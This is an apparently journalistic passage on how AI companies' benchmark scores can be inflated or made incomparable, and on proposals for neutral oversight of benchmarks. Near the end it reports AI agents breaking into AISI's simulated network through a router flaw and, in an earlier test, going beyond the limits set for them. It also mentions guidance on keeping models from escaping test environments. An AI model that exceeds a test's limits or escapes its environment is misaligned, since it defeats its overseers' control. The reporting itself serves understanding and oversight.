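OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning the benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. The audit is still persuasive because it exposed contamination in OpenAI's own model, and because Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark separately, also considers it flawed.

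#### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro after OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder problems with it and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support on 8 July, just as it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and called for others to build new benchmarks.

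Datacurve had already criticised Pro in May. According to VentureBeat, the company took 30 random tasks from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, its own new benchmark, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each repair worked. Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the repairs it judged wrong and rejected 24% of those it judged correct, while DeepSWE's figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve was promoting a competing product, so its comparison needs an independent check. But OpenAI, which had different interests, also found that Pro often rejected correct solutions.

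*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. OpenAI's September coding results for Astra include DeepSWE and FrontierCode but no edition of SWE-bench. Both replacements come from companies that sell training data or coding agents.

### Choosing the harness and instructions

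Astra's best results with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses were 37 points apart, which is direct evidence that a company can raise its score through its choice of harness. Instructions might have a similar effect. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message with instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated tidying and unnecessary test files, and produce "clean, mergeable code". These are largely the qualities that FrontierCode's grader rewards.

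OpenAI discloses the message in a footnote. It says the text resembles part of the instructions it gives models in Codex, and that it didn't optimise the wording for the benchmark. But it gives no score without the message, so readers can't tell how much the message helped. Astra still finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on both FrontierCode task sets.

Anthropic also adjusts benchmarks. According to other footnotes on the same page, it used modified tasks and grading for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 and made three changes to BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. OpenAI used the official OSWorld settings for its comparison but kept Anthropic's modified BenchCAD results. Readers who skip the footnotes may wrongly assume that every model in a row took the same test.

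### Seeing the questions early: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a single-model test made up of very hard mathematics problems, and its funding has been disputed. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, when other models were scoring below 2%. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that this funding had become public only on the day of the o3 announcement.

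According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see every problem and every solution except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as an independent check. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

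Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI didn't explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see them. The contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

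A developer with early access to the problems could train a model on them. It could also test successive versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score, without training on the problems. OpenAI verbally promised Epoch AI that it wouldn't train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders can't check either statement.

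Some later evidence suggests that access made little difference. *FrontierMath* gained a harder section, Tier 4, and OpenAI had 28 of its original 48 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, and that Epoch AI had withheld five of those eight from OpenAI. The model solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. The opposite result would be more likely if OpenAI had trained it on the solutions. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the result doesn't apply to o3. The evidence shows that OpenAI had privileged access the public didn't know about, but not that this access raised a score.

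Epoch AI has since changed how it handles such arrangements. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. For a newer set of unsolved problems, described on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers companies the programs that check solutions for a fee. It promises to give everyone access on the same terms, with no exclusive access.

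The benchmark also had ordinary mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the total. Those errors may well have distorted published scores more than OpenAI's access did.

### Publishing the best of many versions: Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The dispute over its rankings also comes from tests of single models. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale for such scores:

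chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under false names before release. In the period before Meta launched Llama 4, it had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could compare the private results, release the version that did best, and leave the others unpublished.

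Publishing only the highest score from several versions of a model raises the published score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck gives each version's score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

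Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its competitors. They had a commercial interest in the outcome, but most of their claims are about records and experiments that others can examine.

#### Arena's reply

Arena disputed both the claim of unfairness and the size of the effect. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as its system could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It said the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

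That last point is correct, but the objection still holds. Ordinary noise gives a developer that can discard its unlucky results an advantage over one that submits a single version and has to accept its score.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. The paper by Singh and colleagues reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as people cast new votes.

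New votes can remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between versions. Arena considers the second part legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version voters like best may not be the best at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a special version, customised to appeal to people. Meta released a different version to the public. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but TNW notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged them.

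Simon Willison, an independent software developer, was disappointed that Arena's first response avoided what he considered the paper's most interesting point. He thinks a leaderboard that lets companies test dozens of models and publish only the one that scores best encourages them to game it.

#### What changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a score that includes votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must also confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release.

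However, companies can still test several versions privately, withdraw any of them and keep the results to themselves. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later edition of Arena's policy, contains the same rules and covers agents as well as chatbots. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that Arena now scores agents on measures including how reliably they use a command line. Choosing the best of many versions could therefore affect agent rankings too.

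A milder form of the practice is already common in agent testing. According to the Astra launch page, each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort setting. That is useful to a customer who can choose the same setting, but if a company runs each setting only once, part of the highest score is probably luck.

### Training on similar tasks

A company can improve its score without seeing any test questions by training on similar ones. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on other kinds of test improved little, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to do well on Arena's sort of question.

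Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model grades it, not people. The researchers answer in their paper that ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with Arena's. The experiment is good evidence that such training can work, but it doesn't show that any particular company has done it.

Some companies had more opportunity than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while the developers of 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. Arena states in its policy that it shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

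Companies that sell training data have the clearest motive to influence agent benchmark scores. Scale AI or Datacurve could publish a hard test and then sell developers practice tasks that resemble it. The customers' scores would rise, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement carried over to other work. This possibility is a reason to ask such companies what they sell and to whom, but it is not evidence that either company does this.

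### Leaving out results, and changing them

The clearest evidence that companies withhold results comes from Arena, where even the researchers who counted Meta's private versions did not have access to those versions' final scores. Evidence about agent benchmarks is much thinner, because outsiders can't tell whether a blank cell in a company's table means a bad result or a test that was never run. OpenAI did not withhold every unfavorable result, since it published the five on which Astra trailed a Claude model.

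Published results can also change. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch page for Astra, took it down and republished it that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that figures for five benchmarks had changed. The last column below comes from a 5 September copy of the page.

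| Benchmark and model | First version | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (internal edition), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
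| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The changes to the hallucination and FrontierMath figures made Astra look better against its competitors, and OpenAI reversed them within two days. The ExploitBench change made Astra look worse, because it doubled the score of the older model that Astra was supposed to surpass. The HealthBench changes helped Anthropic. TNW concludes that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI, which is fair judging by their size, but the changes to two of the five benchmarks worked against it.

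Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points on FrontierMath also looks smaller when counted in problems. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, so the fall amounts to four problems. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that many.

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the page to give its best estimates for the models people can use. The 11.5% for Sol on ExploitBench, for example, came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI first said it had taken the page down because of a software bug, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

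Experts disagreed about what the changes meant. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because the model, its settings and the grading are usually still changing in the days before a launch. The archived copies show which numbers changed but not why.

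One company can control much of a comparison. For HealthBench, OpenAI built the benchmark, ran the Claude models on it and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Other people can repeat that test, but the hallucination test is internal, and Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of questions. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers if there were 100 questions, or 220 if there were 10,000.

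## Can a company's benchmark become a neutral standard?

A benchmark is a neutral standard if its tasks, rules and reporting favour no competitor and competitors accept it. Companies' benchmarks often gain acceptance. AI companies compared their models on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months, although OpenAI had helped choose its tasks. OpenAI has also published FrontierCode results in which its own model scored lower than a Claude model. But a company may report its score on a benchmark just because customers expect to see it, so wide use is weak evidence of fairness.

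### Why a company might build a good test, and why rivals might object

Good tasks are expensive to write, and companies can pay for them. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task, so 100 tasks would take one person about two years of full-time work. Companies also see the work agents have to do. Sierra sells customer-service agents, so its staff can learn what customers ask for and where agents go wrong.

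When a company publishes its tasks and grader, its rivals can check them. Because Sierra had made τ-bench's tasks public, Zhu and colleagues could show that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks. University teams make similar mistakes. The grader for WebArena, a university benchmark, also accepted empty replies.

But finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks whether the tools in four agent benchmarks match their descriptions. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behaved differently than the agent would expect. In September 2026, the researchers sent their findings and suggested repairs to the teams behind three of the benchmarks. They couldn't report faults in the fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, because its makers have switched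 off public fault reports and decline reports from outsiders.

A company that builds a benchmark keeps control of it and gains from the results. This can bias the test even if everyone is honest. Suppose company A tries a new benchmark on its own agent first. Its engineers look into each failure and correct the tasks where the grader was wrong. Nobody does this for company B's agent, so more of the faults that hurt B remain, and the finished benchmark favours A even though every correction was justified.

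A company can also put its own model at a disadvantage if it picks hard tasks by keeping the ones that model fails. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five particular models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against any new one. If two models each know half the answers, and the test keeps only questions the first got wrong, the first will score about zero and the second could still score 50%. So outsiders need to know how the company chose the tasks as well as who paid for them.

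*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects more broadly that powerful organisations capture AI evaluation and game it. It calls on regulators to require democratic oversight through repeated, local tests of each use, with criteria that the people affected can contest. An airline could test agents this way with its own rulebook. But hundreds of local tests wouldn't give buyers a common ranking, which is one of the main reasons they want a standard.

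### Who controls what

"Who built it?" is too broad a question, because a builder can give up some kinds of control and keep others:

| Benchmark | Who writes or selects the tasks | Who runs the official tests | Who can see the answers | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers | Mostly the companies that want a score | Anyone | Its makers |
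| HealthBench, on the Astra launch page | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anyone | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode | Project maintainers working with Cognition | Cognition | Cognition | Cognition |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for part of it | Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
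| TPC-A, a database test from 1989 | Competing vendors together | The vendor, later with an outside auditor | Anyone | The vendors, by vote |

Each kind of control over a benchmark allows a different bias. A company that writes the tasks can choose work its product does well. If it runs the tests, it can choose a favourable harness or repeat an unlucky run. If it sees the answers, it can train on them. If it controls the rules, it can drop tasks, change the grading or retire the benchmark after seeing the results.

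If an outside body runs a secret test, companies can't train on the tasks, but the public can't check them either, so it matters more who wrote them. Wohnig and colleagues make this point about private benchmarks in general, where the owner alone controls access, updates and scoring.

Under TPC-A, vendors tested their own products, which may look odd today, but competing companies wrote the rules and rivals could challenge any result.

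### How competitors took over an IBM test

In the early 1980s, businesses began to process each customer's transaction on a computer as it happened, and computer makers competed to show whose system was fastest. Many used TP1, an IBM benchmark that later entered the public domain. According to Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, TP1 had two major faults. It simulated cash-machine transactions but left out the network and the people at the machines, which inflated the speeds. Its definition was also vague, and nobody supervised the tests.

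In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a better test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. Vendors also had to publish the total cost of the system, including five years of maintenance. But they still ran the test unsupervised, and often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down. According to Shanley, misleading claims increased.

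In August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The council published TPC-A, based on DebitCredit, in 1989 and TPC-B, based on the TP1 model, in 1990. A benchmark that began inside one company became an industry standard after a council of competitors took over the rules.

The council's members had their own interests. TPC-B still left out the network and terminals, which suited companies that sold only servers or database software. Opponents warned that it would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were. The council voted to approve it, but customers never accepted it as widely as TPC-A.

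#### Reports, challenges and auditors

The council required a "full disclosure report" with every result, so that rivals could see how the vendor had run the test. Rivals soon complained about what they read, but the council had no procedure for settling complaints. During 1990 and 1991, it assigned them to a technical board, which investigates each complaint and recommends a decision. The full council then votes, and removes the result if it finds a serious breach.

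Vendors could still exaggerate valid results in their advertisements. In June 1991, the council adopted rules that require publicity to be accurate and reasonably complete. It has sometimes fined companies for major violations or ordered them to retract claims.

Another gap came to light in 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software purely to raise its TPC-A results. The firm said a typical customer wouldn't use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which didn't mention such options. The council never decided who was right, but it banned "benchmark specials", which are products, settings or prices that mainly improve a test result and have no matching real-world use. The ban took effect in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew its results by October.

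Until then, rivals could challenge a result only after the vendor had advertised it. The council began requiring an auditor to approve each result before publication, and Tech Monitor reports that vendors had to pay for this. The council decides who can be an auditor. Its current policies require candidates to pass an exam and an interview and then serve an apprenticeship (TPC, 2024). An auditor paid by vendors has a reason to please them, but could lose certification for doing so.

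Shanley was the council's chief executive, so this is an insider's history, but it acknowledges that rising scores overstated progress. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second and the highest ever was 3,692, a 111-fold increase. Shanley says real performance rose by less than that. Vendors had hardly tuned their systems for the first results and later learned from each other how to do well on the test.

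#### Where the rules failed

Vendors found loopholes that had little to do with speed. In some of the worst gaming of TPC-C, a later test, vendors manipulated the prices they used for their equipment, according to IT Jungle (2004). Companies also kept breaking the advertising rules, and TPC's *Press Releases* page lists a public reprimand of Oracle in 2009.

The council has less control over results that a company never submits. In June 2020, Nvidia published results for two TPC data-analysis tests and said one of its systems was 37 times as fast as the previous record holder on the smaller test. Seven months later, the council accused Nvidia of altering the benchmark and failing to submit official results, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the council to submit them.

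TPC allows people to adapt its tests but requires anyone who publishes the results to say that they are not comparable with official ones. A similar rule for agent benchmarks would have applied to the Astra launch page, where OpenAI kept results from Anthropic's modified version of BenchCAD.

### SPEC and MLPerf

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, also dates from 1988 and began as a group of computer makers. Its best-known benchmarks time a processor on a set of real programs. The vendor runs the test and submits the result with the settings it used, and a committee that includes rival companies reviews the submission before SPEC publishes the result.

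SPEC's processor tests have two kinds of score. For the "base" score, the vendor must use the same settings for all programs in a given programming language. For the "peak" score, it can tune the settings for each program. The difference between the scores shows how much tuning helps. ARC Prize's two harnesses similarly show how much a company's memory features help its model.

Even expert reviewers can miss a benchmark special for a long time. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler (software that turns code into processor instructions) had been written using prior knowledge of one of the test programs to make that program run faster.

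MLPerf began in 2018 as a joint project of companies and universities, and the industry group MLCommons now runs it. It measures how fast computer systems train AI models or run them. In its "closed" division, entrants must use equivalent models, so the results mostly reflect the hardware and software. The "open" division lets entrants change the model. Entrants submit their code and results, and inspect each other's entries before MLCommons publishes them all together.

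In MLPerf's training tests, entrants repeat each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, so nobody can publish only a lucky run. But entrants can choose which tests to enter. A missing result, like a blank cell in an AI company's launch table, may mean the company did badly or never tried.

### What doesn't carry over to agents

Much of this could work for agent benchmarks. Companies could publish costs beside scores, let others check results before release and rivals challenge them, and accept rules for advertising. They could do this even if the benchmark's original builder sold a competing product.

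Publishing the tasks is harder. A model may remember a software repair it saw during training, whereas a database gains little from having processed the same transactions before, unless the vendor has built in a special trick. If every result came with the tasks and full logs, rivals could check it, but their next models could learn from those tasks and logs.

Auditors would also struggle to confirm what they had tested. With database software, they can check that customers can buy the version they tested. But a company can change an AI model on its own servers and keep the name, as Kapoor and colleagues found.

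The ban on benchmark specials would also be hard to apply, because training a model on software repairs may both raise its benchmark score and make it better at repairing software. An auditor could compare the model's gain on the benchmark with its gain on new tasks of the same kind. A gain largely confined to one kind of test, like the one Singh and colleagues produced with Arena conversations, suggests special preparation, but most real cases would be less clear.

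Agent benchmarks also become outdated faster than the database benchmark TPC-A, which was most popular four years after its first results. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in late November, though the two scores came from different harnesses. A slow appeals process might end only after everyone had moved on to another test.

### Secret tasks with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They use "content" to mean the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method for combining the results. They use "design" to mean the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

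They support secrecy with an early test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones. They also draw on economic models of incentives. Suppose a benchmark has a coding part and a customer-service part, and its owner announces that one will count double but not which. A developer that dislikes risk will then work on both. If it knew the weights, it might neglect the part that counted less.

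The SAT, an American college entrance exam, comes close to what Truong and colleagues want. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. By contrast, HELM, a Stanford benchmark for language models, publishes almost everything, including the models' answers, which makes its results easy to check but also makes it easy to train models on its questions.

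Truong and colleagues also praise the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any company can submit its software, and NIST tests it on images the company hasn't seen. NIST doesn't sell face recognition, and it publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

This arrangement is hard to copy for AI agents because companies rarely hand over their best models, so testers usually send their secret tasks to the companies' servers instead. An agent also sends back what it finds at each step, so a long run can reveal much of the test environment. Truong and colleagues recognise the risk that companies will record the tasks, and recommend replacing them regularly. That would be expensive at FrontierCode's 40 hours or more per task.

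The proposal is also unclear about how much of the grading should be public. Truong and colleagues count the grading rule as private but later list scoring methods among the things to publish. This matters a lot for agents. If Sierra had hidden τ-bench's grader, Zhu and colleagues might never have found the flaw in its airline tasks. An owner could publish the grading program and a few sample tasks and keep the rest secret, but outsiders still couldn't see faults in the secret tasks.

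Supporters of full openness reject this compromise. They argue that any secret part favours those with privileged access, and that benchmark makers should deal with contamination by adding new tasks. Others think secrecy matters more than letting outsiders repeat a test, because models can memorise anything public. Truong and colleagues see merit in both views, but they also point out that Scale AI runs secret leaderboards while selling training data, a conflict of interest that publishing the design can't remove.

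### Sealed tests run by a community

PeerBench, the system that Wohnig and colleagues propose, would spread control among many people. Two members of the team work for a company, Forest AI. They want AI testing to resemble a supervised exam, with secret questions that expire after use. Their prototype works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a private test with a scoring program, and registers a code computed from both. Any later change to the test would no longer match the code.
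2. The contributor puts the test to all registered models, saves their answers and calculates the scores.
3. At least three reviewers see small samples of the test, check the scoring and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test joins a pool of current tests. When it leaves the pool, PeerBench publishes it with the answers and reviews, and never uses it again.

Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit and lose it if they cheated. A model's score is a weighted average, and the weight of each test is:

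weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (contributor's reputation ÷ 100, up to a maximum of 2)

If the formula gives a negative weight, the weight is set to zero. A test with an average rating of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. But a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.25 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more. Reputation grows with the number of good tests a person submits, so prolific contributors could have bad tests counted. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as an example that others may change.

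The reviewers' incentives are a more serious weakness. Their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see each other's reviews. A reviewer who reports a fault that everyone else has missed would lose reputation, so the safest strategy is to copy the others.

Wohnig and colleagues discuss when PeerBench should test new models. If it tests each one immediately, a company may already have recorded the current tests when it entered an earlier model. If it tests all models together on new questions, no company gets this advantage, but developers have to wait and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. PeerBench would use some tests for each method and label the scores to show which was used. The prototype prioritizes immediate testing.

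PeerBench also spreads control less than it appears to. Each contributor writes a test, runs it and sees the answers, so the system depends on later checks to catch anyone who leaks a test or favours a model. Wohnig and colleagues say that models should run in a sealed environment, but their prototype sends questions to the companies' own servers. PeerBench is also built around questions and answers. To test agents, it would need rules for harnesses, tools and computing resources, and reviewers would have to inspect whole environments instead of short samples.

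### Outside bodies that run every published test

Companies could also let outsiders run all the tests whose results they publish at a launch. In one version, a company would give an independent organisation access to a model at least a week before release. The organisation would test the model with a standard set-up and, if the company wished, with the company's own harness, then publish all the results on launch day. Several funders would share the cost, and AI companies would have no seats on the organisation's board.

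This would remove many of the differences that make scores hard to compare. For example, Anthropic averaged Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified over 25 runs and Opus 4.7's over five, while OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks when it tested several models.

The tester would have to confirm that the company released the same model it had submitted. With Llama 4, Meta entered one version in Arena and released another. A week is also a short time for running long agent tasks. And unless the tester required a fixed set of tests, companies could still avoid the ones they expected to do badly on.

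Money could compromise the tester too. Wohnig and colleagues mention Moody's, which rates the safety of bonds, as an example of credible oversight. But the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, and before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Shared funding would reduce this danger, but a tester would still need companies' permission to test unreleased models, so a company could punish a harsh report by refusing access next time.

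### How much benchmark papers disclose

Full disclosure is easier to set up, because a company or research team could keep running its own tests as long as it reported exactly how it ran them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited benchmark papers after finding two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

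The audit's overall scores for eight agent benchmarks and four older ones combine several types of information. For each type of information, a paper gets 1 if it is disclosed, 0.5 if it is partly disclosed and 0 if it is missing. The averages were:

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, choice of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
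| Model settings and number of runs | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Removing the harness category, which applies only to agents, would slightly lower the agent benchmarks' average, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the category pulls the average down. The cost scores are less reliable. One older paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got none for similar information. But even without the cost and harness categories, agent benchmarks would average 0.48 and older ones 0.71.

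The single auditor judged two of the agent benchmarks from only a summary and the project's web page. But different judgments about a few scores wouldn't close the gap, because more than 20 of the agent papers' 40 scores would have to rise by half a point. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because 12 well-known papers may not represent the field. The τ-bench paper, for instance, does report costs but wasn't among them.

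Better disclosure seems achievable. AgentBench, a set of eight test environments, scored 0.70, partly because its paper reports how many failures of each type occurred. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers. They recommend that harnesses automatically save the missing details after each run. A leaderboard could then show which details each entrant had disclosed. This would help readers spot unfair comparisons, but it couldn't show that a company had reported every run or that its model hadn't been trained on the tasks.

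### What official and industry bodies ask for

Most official guidance on AI testing is voluntary, and the main binding rules concern dangerous models, not claims about which model is best:

| Rules or guidance | Binding? | Do they cover agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Indirectly, through the models inside them |
| EU code of practice for those models | No, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Partly, since it calls for realistic tools in tests |
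| NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks | No | Its focus is language models, but much of its advice suits agent tests |
| NIST's agent standards initiative | No | Yes, with an emphasis on security and on agents working together |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | No, unless a contract requires it | Yes, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, not benchmark scores |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | No | No, it grades the safety of chatbots' answers |
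| US cybersecurity agencies' guidance of October 2026 | No | Yes, in its advice on secure test environments |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. It doesn't specify a benchmark or who should own one. The code of practice adds detail and calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Both deal with serious risks to the public, so a company could comply with them and still publish a flattering comparison of coding scores.

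In early 2026, NIST issued draft guidance on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Soon afterwards, it began work on standards for agents. Neither makes any company's benchmark an official standard.

MLCommons, an industry body, publishes some of the questions in its AILuminate benchmark for practice and keeps others secret for official grading. AILuminate is simpler than an agent benchmark because a chatbot answers each question without changing an environment.

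In October 2026, American agencies including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued guidance recommending independent testing of the most advanced AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. The guidance is mainly about stopping models from escaping these environments.

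### When a public institute runs the test

A public institute's tests can go wrong even though it has no model to sell. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to test whether AI agents could break in. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

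*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each agent in the test started on a computer with access to the network but no login details for it. The agent had to obtain a scrambled version of the administrator's password from the research department's systems. AISI intended the agent to break into outward-facing computers first, but a mistake in the router's settings let the agent disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly.

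The error means the test can't show that the models would have completed the whole attack from the intended starting point. They still had to defeat well-protected systems, and AISI says they invented new techniques and built their own tools to do so. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also still useful if that model had the same advantage and still failed.

AISI disclosed the error and other limitations in its technical report. The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' safeguards were also off. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions the safeguards but not the router, so someone who read only the abstract would miss an important qualification.

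An earlier problem affected the world outside the test. According to CyberScoop, AISI said in August 2026 that agents had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it acknowledged that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". OpenAI reported incidents with its models in outside evaluations, and CyberScoop names Irregular, a private testing firm, as another tester involved. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

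Zero Energy also can't be used to rank AI companies yet, because all three models tested came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.
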